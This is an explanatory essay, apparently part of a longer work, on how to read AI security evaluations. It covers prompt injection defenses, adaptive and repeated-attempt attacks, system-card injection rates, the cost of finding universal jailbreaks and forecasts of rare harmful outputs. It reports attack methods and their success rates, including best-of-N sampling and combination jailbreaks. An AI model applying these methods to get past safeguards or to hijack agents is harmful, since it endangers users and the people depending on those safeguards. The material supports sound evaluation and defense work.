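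In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds, revising its approach as it went. It made more than 20,000 attacks against nine versions of the defence. Every version that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The version that didn't fail was an ordinary program that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

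The rule of three doesn't apply here, because the attempts built on one another and a different attacker might have tried something else. So 15,000 trials without a failure don't justify the upper bound of 0.02% that the rule would put on the failure rate. The task also suits a filter, because the defender knows exactly which secrets must not get out, and a program can look for those much more easily than it can recognise, say, dangerous medical advice.

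Another approach is to limit what an AI agent can do, whatever the model has read. DRIFT, a defence of this kind, did fairly well in *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks against each defence:

| Model | Static attacks on DRIFT | Adaptive attacks on DRIFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The adaptive attacks at least doubled the success rate on each model, but the rate stayed below 10%. Success rose to levels that would worry a user against most of the other defences that had stopped the static attacks.

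AutoDojo's attacker did worse than the static one against some weak defences, because AutoDojo required every attack to differ from the known ones. A real attacker could use known or new attacks, whichever worked better, so a buyer should look at the higher of the two attack success rates.

None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke restricts an agent's actions from outside the model in this way. They left out CaMeL, a well-known defence that does, which five of the 14 researchers had helped to design. Their result is therefore strong evidence about defences that try to make a model recognise or ignore malicious text, but much weaker evidence about defences that would still work if the model were completely fooled.

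*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for the second group. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker knows the rules that govern the agent's actions and tries to get around them in 629 test cases. Testers also record how much useful work the agent still does and how often it has to ask the user for permission, because a user tired of requests may approve anything. The newer defences are stronger if attacks hardly ever succeed under these conditions. Frequent success would mean the field has repeated its mistake of trusting tests against attackers who don't adapt.

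### A head start in a hacking test

Testers can give an attacker a better position as well as better information. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models as attackers on a simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two newer models, with their safeguards disabled, broke in on all 23 runs they completed between them. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

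Two features of the test made a 100% success rate easier to reach. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a badly configured router let the models reach protected parts of the network from the start, and that nobody was there to respond to alarms. The rate therefore doesn't show how often the models would succeed from outside the network or against a security team. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI plans to test attacks from outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

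The result still matters because real intruders often get a foothold, for instance with a stolen password, and a company may want to know what they could do next. AISI also regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do, since more time or a human helper might help them do more.

### When the defender expects too much of the attacker

Assuming that the attacker knows everything is cautious, but it leads to a larger loss than necessary if he doesn't. A company that expects the fraudster to see each day's assignment will guard A every day and lose 4. If he knows only the probabilities, it could have lost 2.86 with the 5/7 defence, so overestimating him increases its loss by 1.14. Underestimating him is worse in this case, because the 5/7 defence loses 5.71 to a fraudster who can see the assignment, 1.71 more than guarding A every day.

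In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) looked for a drawback of this kind in a simulated network of 50 computers. An attacker tried to spread ransomware, malicious software that locks up computers until the owner pays, and won by controlling more than 80% of the network. A defender could scan machines, strengthen them or restore them to their original state. Each of these actions carried a penalty because it interfered with people's work. Both sides were AI programs that learned by playing thousands of games.

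The researchers trained one defender against an attacker who saw only the machines he controlled and their neighbours, and another against an attacker who saw everything the defender saw. They then ran 500 test games for each pairing of defender and attacker. Each defender did relatively well against the sort of attacker it had trained against, but the one trained against the less informed attacker did significantly better on average.

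The pessimistic defender relied more on the most expensive response, restoring machines in 42% of its moves compared with 33% for the other defender, and spent less effort on strengthening machines beforehand. It had learned to limit its losses rather than to win, and longer training made it perform worse.

Galinkin and colleagues conclude that developers should model what real attackers are likely to know. Their experiment supports this for programs that learn by trial and error, which can get stuck on a poor strategy when the opponent is too strong. It doesn't prove that planning for the worst case is a mistake in general. In the two-channel game, a company can calculate the exact best defence against a fully informed fraudster, whereas the pessimistic defender in the simulation never found the equivalent defence. Both simulated defenders also did well against a simple scripted attacker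 that was absent from their training, so training against an opponent that learns seems to help whatever that opponent can see.

Galinkin and colleagues raise the more general problem that on most days there may be no attacker. In the surveys they cite, 20% to 32% of security alerts are false alarms. A defender who assumes a clever intruder is behind every alert will keep shutting down machines that have nothing wrong with them.

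Defences for AI models have the same difficulty. AutoDojo found that defences which stopped the static attacks often left the assistant substantially less useful, and Nasr and colleagues found that filters couldn't catch the better-disguised attacks without blocking many more harmless documents. An attack success rate doesn't measure these losses, so a useless model that refused every request would score 0% even against an attacker who knew everything about it.

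### Attackers who make mistakes

An attacker may know everything about a defence and still choose badly. Game theorists often model this with quantal response, in which the attacker usually picks good targets but sometimes picks worse ones. If the attacker's expected payoff from target j is U(j), he chooses it with probability

exp(λ × U(j)) ÷ (the sum of exp(λ × U) over all targets)

The number λ (lambda) measures how reliably the attacker picks the best target. When λ is zero, he chooses completely at random, and as λ grows, he comes closer to always picking the best one.

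Small mistakes can matter a great deal when the attacker's gains don't match the defender's losses. In the earlier version of the two-channel game, where the fraudster gained 3 from A and 6 from B, the company guarded A a third of the time, which left him indifferent between the two. The standard solution assumed that he would then choose B, giving the company an average loss of 1.33. A quantal attacker splits his attacks evenly between equally attractive targets, whatever the value of λ. Half of his attacks therefore hit A, where the company loses 6.67 on average, so its overall average loss is 4.00, three times the figure in the standard solution.

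Guarding A slightly more often, with probability 0.34, is the usual remedy and barely helps against this attacker. When λ is 2, he picks B just 53% of the time, and the company loses 3.82.

To steer an attacker like this away from A, the company has to make A clearly worse for him. If it guards A 49% of the time, he goes to A in only about 6% of cases and the company loses 2.14. That is 1.68 less than it would lose to him with the finely balanced defence. Against a perfect attacker, however, guarding A 49% of the time would lose 1.96, which is 0.60 more than the 1.36 lost with the finely balanced defence.

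*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, August 2026) studied the same problem on a simulated network of 16 machines with real, publicly known security flaws. The defender sets up a decoy to trap an intruder. The attacker knows how likely each machine is to have the decoy but not where it is, which is the case in the third row of the two-channel table. Several machines are copies of one another, as they would be in many companies, so the attacker often has equally good targets to choose from.

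With the standard solution, the defender would score −77.55 (closer to zero is better), assuming the attacker settled ties in the defender's favour. The score fell to −78.87 if the attacker instead considered every target within half a point of his best and chose the one that was worst for the defender.

That is a change of less than 2%, but the change can be much larger. When Rahman and colleagues rated the same flaws with an older version of the standard severity scale, the solution's predicted value was −63.1, but the actual value was about −80. Nine targets in that game were equally good for the attacker, but some were far more damaging to the defender than others, so the size of the error depended almost entirely on how the attacker chose among them.

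In some of these games, an imperfect attacker can hurt the defender more than a perfect one. On a smaller network of eight machines, the defender's best possible score was −48.94 against a perfect attacker, −47.34 against one who chose nearly at random (λ = 0.1), and −51.19 against one in between (λ = 0.5). The attacker wants something different from what the defender fears, so his mistakes can take him to targets that hurt the defender more, which can't happen in a zero-sum game. A defender who assumes perfect play to be cautious may therefore be less cautious than it thinks.

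Rahman and colleagues then let the defender plan for a quantal attacker. The resulting defence beat the standard one in all 144 combinations of assumed and actual λ they tried, so the defender didn't need to guess λ correctly. It also did better against several attackers who made other kinds of mistakes. It lost slightly, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, to attackers who usually or always chose a single best target.

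The gains were often small. On the 16-machine network with the newer severity scale, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points on scores of about −77. The gains of 46% to 175% in the paper's summary come from separate tests in which the researchers rebuilt the payoffs for each setting. Percentage gains are also hard to interpret when a score has no natural zero, so the gains in points are a better guide.

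The study covers a single attack by an attacker who doesn't learn, and both of its networks use the same eight security flaws. The usual estimates of λ, between 0.5 and 2, come from experiments in which people played games about physical security. An AI model attacking a network may make fewer mistakes than those people did, or quite different ones.

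## How attempts, time and money change the result

An attacker who chooses badly can usually try again, and enough tries make up for many bad choices. An attack success rate therefore means little without its attempt budget, the number of tries, hours or dollars an attacker in the test may use.

### One try, ten tries, a hundred

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier tries. All k tries then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

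1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, 63% within a hundred and over 99% within 500.

AI developers publish a document called a system card that describes their tests of each major model, and some of these cards give results for different numbers of attempts. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Putting 4.7% into the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is a little too high, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

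The likely explanation is that some targets are much harder to break than others. The attacker breaks the easy ones within the first few tries, then uses the remaining tries on targets that are much harder than average. Two invented mixtures of targets show how well this can explain the numbers. In mixture 1, each try has a 7.5% chance against 63% of the targets and no chance against the rest. In mixture 2, each try has an 8% chance against 59% of the targets and a 0.1% chance against the other 41%.

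| Tries | Measured | All targets equally hard | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 33.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| 1,000 | – | 100% | 63.0% | 84.9% |

Both mixtures fit the three published figures closely, but their predictions differ by 22 percentage points after 1,000 tries. A tester who stops at 100 tries can't know which mixture is right, so they can't tell a buyer whether the surviving targets are safe or just take more tries to break.

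If the tries against each target are independent, differences in difficulty between targets always make the result lower than the formula's value. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed that value, because the fiftieth try is more likely to succeed than the first.

### Fifteen successes, all in one place

The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives more direct evidence that targets differ. Anthropic tested the model against prompt injection while it was writing code, operating a desktop computer and using a web browser. For each setting, the card gives the share of all tries that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one try did. The results below are for the model with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards. The last column shows what the formula would give if every scenario were equally hard.

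| Setting | Tries per scenario | Successful tries | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Desktop | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

On the desktop, the attacker succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 tries. Every success came in one scenario, where about one try in 13 worked. All 2,600 tries at the other 13 scenarios failed.

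The coding and desktop rows have almost the same share of successful tries, but a company would draw different conclusions from them. A third of the coding scenarios had a weakness that a patient attacker could find. The desktop had one weakness, which the developer could examine and perhaps repair.

For other models, the setting matters even more. The same tests on Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, had success rates of 0.45% for coding, 0.82% for the desktop and 29.7% for the browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had the desktop as its weak side. As VentureBeat reported from that model's card, no coding attack succeeded in 200 attempts, while a single attempt on the desktop succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the desktop figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. (If every target had been equally hard, it would have passed 99% by the 25th.)

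Part of the spread comes from the tests themselves. Anthropic used Shade, an attack program made by Gray Swan, for coding and the desktop, and professional red-teamers for the browser. A high browser figure could mean that the browser is more exposed, that the humans were better attackers, or both. Users of Anthropic's browser products also have protections that the table leaves out. When Anthropic switched on its strongest set, none of the browser attacks on Opus 5 or Mythos 5 worked.

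### The same model in two system cards

To compare models from different developers, Anthropic uses a prompt injection benchmark that Gray Swan built with AISI, AISI's US counterpart and several AI companies. The July version had 1,130 attacks from a public contest, chosen because they worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is still higher than the 15-attempt rate for Opus 5. Muse Spark had the lowest 15-attempt success rate among other companies' models, at 16.5%.

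Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's card rather than OpenAI's. The benchmark also uses a fixed set of attacks, so it shows little about how well Sol or Opus 5 would resist an attacker who studied that specific model.

A few months later, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic published results from an updated version of the benchmark, with 1,804 attacks and 37 scenarios instead of 28.

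| Model | Card | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The figure for Opus 5 more than doubled between the cards, from 2.0% in the older one. On the same test, Fable 5.1 cut the risk by almost four-fifths, to 1.0%. Comparing that 1.0% with the older card's 2.0% would wrongly suggest that Fable 5.1 had only halved the risk. Among other companies' models in the newer card, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

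The test setup changed along with the attacks, because Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave on the filters that catch requests about hacking and biology. These filters are meant to stop people from misusing the model, and when one goes off, an older model may answer instead. This had little effect on the benchmark above, but in the coding test with Shade it made it much easier for a third party to turn the model against its user. The success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% to 2.68% in that test, and the older Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests. Sonnet 5, which passed no requests to another model, scored 0.3% in both cards.

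### Two hundred tries by a better attacker

Counting tries leaves out the work an attacker does beforehand. Gray Swan has since built a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions had 200 tries at each of the same 40 coding scenarios.

| Model | Older Shade, successful tries | Stronger Shade, successful tries | Scenarios broken by stronger Shade |
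|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Some of the successes against Opus 5 were against the older model that answered in its place, but Anthropic reports that the attacker also broke Opus 5 itself. Every success against Fable 5.1 came through the stand-in model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. Probes that scan incoming material for hidden instructions cut the attacker's success rate to 18.21% for Opus 5 and 12.80% for Fable 5.1, but the attacker still broke at least 36 of the 40 scenarios with each model.

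The results differ because the attackers differed, not because Opus 5 got worse. The older attacker had learned its methods against earlier Claude models, and Gray Swan ran it unchanged against the new ones, which gives any new model an advantage. The stronger attacker had practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Anthropic considers this much more generous than the conditions a real attacker would have, and treats the result as a stress test. That seems fair for most attackers today. But "200 tries per scenario" covers two very different amounts of effort, because most of the effort went into training the attacker before the first try.

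### How many tries an attacker gets

A defender can limit the number of tries, so the attempt budget is partly a property of the defence. Suppose each try at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p, and after each failure there is a chance d that the company notices and closes the account. If the attacker keeps going until one or the other happens, the chance of success is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

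If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker whom nobody watches will succeed eventually. If the company catches one failed attempt in ten and bans the account, the attacker has a 34% chance of succeeding before being banned. If it catches half of them, the chance falls to 10%. The model is equally easy to jailbreak in all three cases. An attacker who can freely open new accounts regains most of the lost chance of success, so the benefit of bans depends on how hard it is to get another account.

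Someone who plants prompt injections doesn't need to try the same target repeatedly because, as Anthropic points out, they can send one email to a thousand inboxes. If each email independently has a one in a thousand chance of working, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one victim, even though each user has seen only one attempt. An average over a list of attacks, such as the 0.1% for Fable 5.1, can also hide one attack that works much more often than the rest. A sensible attacker would find that attack first and send it to everybody.

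### The best of 392 answers

Researchers also use attack success rates to compare attack methods, but some of these comparisons are poor because the methods were allowed different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens this to a medical trial that reports survival after two years for one treatment and after three years for another. Each figure may be accurate, but the difference between them doesn't show which treatment is better.

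Their main example is an earlier study of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 for the researchers' own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for a well-known rival, GCG. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers sent the model each harmful request under 49 settings, eight times each. A program then chose the most promising of these 392 answers, and the attack counted as a success if that answer was harmful. For GCG, they judged one answer per request.

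A request that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 therefore shows very little about which method is better. GCG instead used 500 steps to search for text to add to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that it would have been fairer to try 392 of the texts produced during that search.

They then ran their own experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, with 100 harmful requests and 49 answers at each setting of how randomly the model chooses its words. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 0.2 at nearly all settings, but the rate for the best of 49 answers rose steadily as the word choice became more random.

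This happened because the chances of success were spread differently over the requests, even though the average had hardly moved. Suppose 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and 80 never do. The success rate is 20% after one try and still 20% after 49. If each of the 100 requests instead has a 20% chance, the single-answer rate is the same, but practically all of them will have succeeded after 49 tries. More randomness moved Llama 2 some way from the first case towards the second. The Opus 4.5 figures show the same effect of unequal difficulty.

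Repeating a plain request can work nearly as well as a clever attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study and put each one to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, with no jailbreak. The model gave a harmful answer at least once for 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study scored 88%, plus or minus four points, and most of the others scored below 60%. The judges in the two studies were not identical, so the comparison is rough. Llama 2 is also an old model, and ordinary chatbot users can't increase the randomness of its answers as the researchers did. But anyone who proposes a new attack and counts its best result from 50 attempts should have to show that it works better than making the plain request 50 times.

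Some of the 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that the study had classed as forbidden political activity. They found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. A model that gives useful answers to harmless requests therefore gets a higher attack success rate.

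### Two equally safe systems, scored 0.46 and 0.60

Someone or something also has to decide whether each answer counts as a success. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as successes. On average the reported rate is

t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues constructed an example with two systems that an attack really breaks half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each system, but it makes different kinds of mistakes. The reported rates can be worked backwards to find what those mistakes must be:

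system A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

system B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

A buyer would choose system A, although the two are equally safe. The judge's overall accuracy is 80% on both systems, so checking it would not reveal the problem. The tester has to measure t and f separately for each system and use them to correct the reported rates.

The example is invented, but judges do make more errors on some systems than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's usual safe responses as harmful, an error that was rare with other models.

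Repeated attempts make false alarms much more serious. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers. With one attempt per request, the reported success rate is 2%. If one flagged answer counts as a success and the judge's mistakes are independent, the reported rate rises to 26% with 15 attempts and 87% with 100. A tester who allows many attempts should therefore have people check the reported successes, as Nasr and colleagues did.

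### Ten minutes or seven hours

Attempts vary in the time and money they take, so some testers report how much effort an attack took. AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological weapons. Jailbreaking the first took an expert ten minutes with a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI describes this as a 40-fold difference.

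That result is much more informative than two success rates, since both attacks worked well in the end. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a yes-or-no measure would have scored them all the same. The report covers models released up to October 2025.

The exact multiple deserves less weight, because luck could have played a large part if each time comes from a single search. If the two systems were equally hard, and an expert had the same chance of success in every minute of work, the second search would still take at least 42 times as long as the first in about one pair of searches in 43. So the systems were probably not equally hard, but a true ratio of 10 or 100 would fit the evidence quite well.

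The seven-hour figure also applies specifically to biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request much faster, even on the same model. A company could therefore truthfully report that its safeguards had become 40 times as strong, even if its safeguards against fraud had hardly changed.

Expert time measures the effort needed to find a jailbreak, but using one afterwards may take almost no effort. If the expert posts it on a forum, the next attacker needs only a few minutes to copy it, until the company fixes the weakness. AISI expects that a novice working alone would need far longer than its experts did to find one.

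### A price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measures the effort of an attack in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 on requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons and about cyberattacks. They collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums, and a program randomly generated 1,000 combinations of them. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand.

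Testing every combination on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested in three rounds. They first tried each combination on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 different requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72 for that subject. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak.

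| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks in 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above an estimated $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above an estimated $14,000 | 0 |

For Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak, compared with three in four of the expert's. Expertise raised the share proportionally more for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 1.8% to 46%. An attacker who knows which techniques tend to work needs far fewer tries, so knowledge and budget are partly interchangeable.

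These prices cover the fees for using the models. They leave out the cost of building the toolkit and the expert's time, and the expert's time is most of what AISI counts. At $100 an hour, AISI's seven hours would come to $700. The $700 and $14,000 figures concern different models, methods and kinds of expense, so comparing them is not a sound way to rank systems.

Even within FAR.AI's results, the price of a jailbreak depends on how one defines it. The average cost is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. On this measure Grok 4.5 was weakest on cyberattacks, at $24 per jailbreak, according to FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and 50 slight variations on it are not worth much more. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a careful attacker would spend to find a single jailbreak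 and confirm that it works reliably. For Grok 4.5 this came to $102 for chemical weapons and $206 for cyberattacks. Of the four subjects in which the random search had found jailbreaks, cyberattacks had the lowest average cost but the highest cost on this second measure.

The $102 figure assumes that the careful attacker first tries each combination on eight requests and pays for a full test only if it looks promising. Without that check, the same jailbreak would cost $719. The order of the models is probably the most reliable part of the leaderboard. When Timm and colleagues varied many such assumptions, the dollar figures changed but the order stayed the same, with Grok 4.5 cheapest to jailbreak, then Gemini 3.1 Pro, then the other two.

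The automatic judge was another source of error. People checked 600 answers and found that it had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those rates held for every jailbreak, one that really worked on 75% of requests would score about 58% and fail to qualify. A jailbreak would need to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. For biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67% on average. This may partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. It can't be the only reason, because the same judge passed ten biology jailbreaks against an older model, Grok 4.3.

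The judge probably missed few successful attacks on the two strongest models. In a check of 200 answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, people found no real jailbreaks. Its count for the two weaker models is more likely to be too low.

An attacker can choose among all four models. Someone who wants help with explosives has no reason to spend thousands of dollars on Claude Fable 5 if Grok 4.5 will provide similar help for much less. FAR.AI makes this point in its announcement, and it follows from treating the attacker's choice of model as a best response to the models' defenses. Improving the best-defended model's safeguards does little to stop this attacker until the weakest model's safeguards improve too, unless the best-defended model can do something the others can't.

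### What a failed search supports

The $14,000 figure comes from applying the rule of three to a search that found no jailbreaks. Because none of the 1,000 random combinations tested succeeded, the share that would work is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker who draws at random should expect to try more than 330 combinations before finding one that works. Timm and colleagues convert this to dollars using the cost of testing each combination. This is an estimate of the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

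The 67 building blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random draws is therefore compatible with there being hundreds of thousands among them. An attacker who has any way to guess which combinations work won't draw at random.

Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's replies, because such attacks cost too much to run at this scale. They note that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The $14,000 figure therefore does not estimate what an adaptive attack would cost. FAR.AI warns that a model without a known universal jailbreak "is not certified secure", and presents its standard as a minimum.

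The best attack found in testing is a lower bound on what attackers can do. Let S(B) be the highest success rate that any attacker could reach with a budget of B. If a tester spends B and finds an attack that works 30% of the time, S(B) is at least 30%. The same holds for any larger budget, because an attacker with more money can still use the cheaper attack. Failing to find an attack doesn't prove an upper limit, even for B, because someone else might have spent the same amount better.

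A failure rate from a random sample has a confidence interval with an upper and a lower bound, and a larger sample usually narrows it. More red-teaming, by contrast, can only raise the attacker's best result so far or leave it unchanged. When the rate for Opus 5 on the coding test rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, the first figure was still a correct report of what one attacker had achieved.

Kaur's example of a failed red-team campaign showed that a failed search is still evidence. AISI's experts had broken every system they had tested. If they spent a hundred hours on a new one and found no way to break it, we could reasonably conclude that a similar team with a similar budget would probably fail too. We still wouldn't know whether a team could break it in a thousand hours.

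A buyer needs to know whether the tested budget is larger than a real attacker's. An estimate that random search would cost more than $14,000 is reassuring if the attacker is a teenager who copies tricks from a forum. But a criminal group that expected to earn a million dollars from a jailbreak could easily afford that, and it could hire someone with a better search method.

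## Measures between the average and the worst case

A well-funded attacker may search for a long time and find a prompt that hardly any ordinary user would type. Such a prompt barely affects the failure rate. Suppose one prompt in a million gets a harmful answer from a model 90% of the time, and no other prompt does. The failure rate is then 0.9 in a million, or 0.00009%. A million random requests have about a 59% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, while a person who knows the prompt has a 90% chance of getting one on the first try.

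### Two models with the same failure rate

The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that the model shows the behaviour being measured when it answers that prompt once. The failure rate is the average of this probability, h(x) in the formula, over the whole population of uses. Other measures use the same probabilities but depend mainly on the highest ones.

A tail quantile is a threshold. If Q(n) is the threshold for the top 1 in n prompts, then

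share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at least Q(n) = 1/n

Conditional value at risk, which comes from finance, is the average elicitation probability over the worst share s of prompts, such as the worst 5%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure in n uses. If those uses have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The table compares the model above with an imaginary one in which every prompt has the same 0.9 in a million chance of getting a harmful answer.

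| Measure | One dangerous prompt in a million | Risk spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.00009% | 0.00009% |
| Chance of a failure in 1,000 random uses | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Chance of a failure in 1,000,000 random uses | 59% | 59% |
| Average over the worst 5% of prompts | 0.0018% | 0.00009% |
| Average over the worst 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 0.00009% |
| Threshold for the top 1 in 100,000 | 0% | 0.00009% |
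| Threshold for the top 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 0.00009% |
| First try by someone who knows the best prompt | 90% | 0.00009% |

Aggregate risk is the same for the two models, because for independent random uses it depends only on the failure rate and the number of uses. It is still useful for showing what a tiny rate means for a large service. At ten million uses, a failure is practically certain with either model.

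The tail quantile distinguishes the two models only if the tester chooses one far enough into the tail. The threshold for the top 1 in 100,000 is zero for the model with the dangerous prompt, which makes that model look safer than the other.

Conditional value at risk avoids this problem because the dangerous prompt always counts towards the average, but a wide tail dilutes its effect. The average over the worst 5% of prompts is at most 20 times the failure rate, so it is small for any very rare harm. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms such as bias, uses the worst 5% as its main basis for comparing models. That is reasonable for harms that show up in a test of ordinary size, but it would be a poor way to look for one dangerous prompt in a million.

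### Forecasting from near misses

A tester can calculate these measures for an invented model, but a real test is unlikely to include the rarest prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast the measures from near misses. A prompt that the model refuses may still have a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, so a test can help estimate the danger even if every answer was safe.

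Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested Claude models on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers measured elicitation probabilities in three ways:

- They chose one sentence that would give away the dangerous information and calculated the probability of the model producing that exact sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, but it misses every other wording of the same information.
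- They calculated the probability of the key word in that sentence, given the words before it. This is just as cheap, but it assumes that the attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.
- They sampled at least 100 answers to each request and counted how many contained the key word. This is the most realistic method and by far the most expensive, so they used it only in a smaller experiment.

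A test of 1,000 requests gives a rough idea of the threshold for the top 1 in 1,000. A service that expects 100,000 such requests needs the threshold for the top 1 in 100,000, which nobody has observed. Hydrologists have a similar problem when they estimate the worst flood in a century from 30 years of records. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns.

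Jones and colleagues assume the pattern known as the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. For high scores, the Gumbel pattern implies a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ a × ψ + b

The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to rarer requests. Each time the requests become ten times rarer, the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose the threshold probability is 10⁻⁶ for the top 1 in 100 requests and 10⁻⁵ for the top 1 in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5, so it should be about 4.17 for the top 1 in 10,000, 3.47 for the top 1 in 100,000 and 2.89 for the top 1 in 1 million.

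| Requests | Threshold elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Test |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 780 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against the highest elicitation probability in much larger sets of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried.

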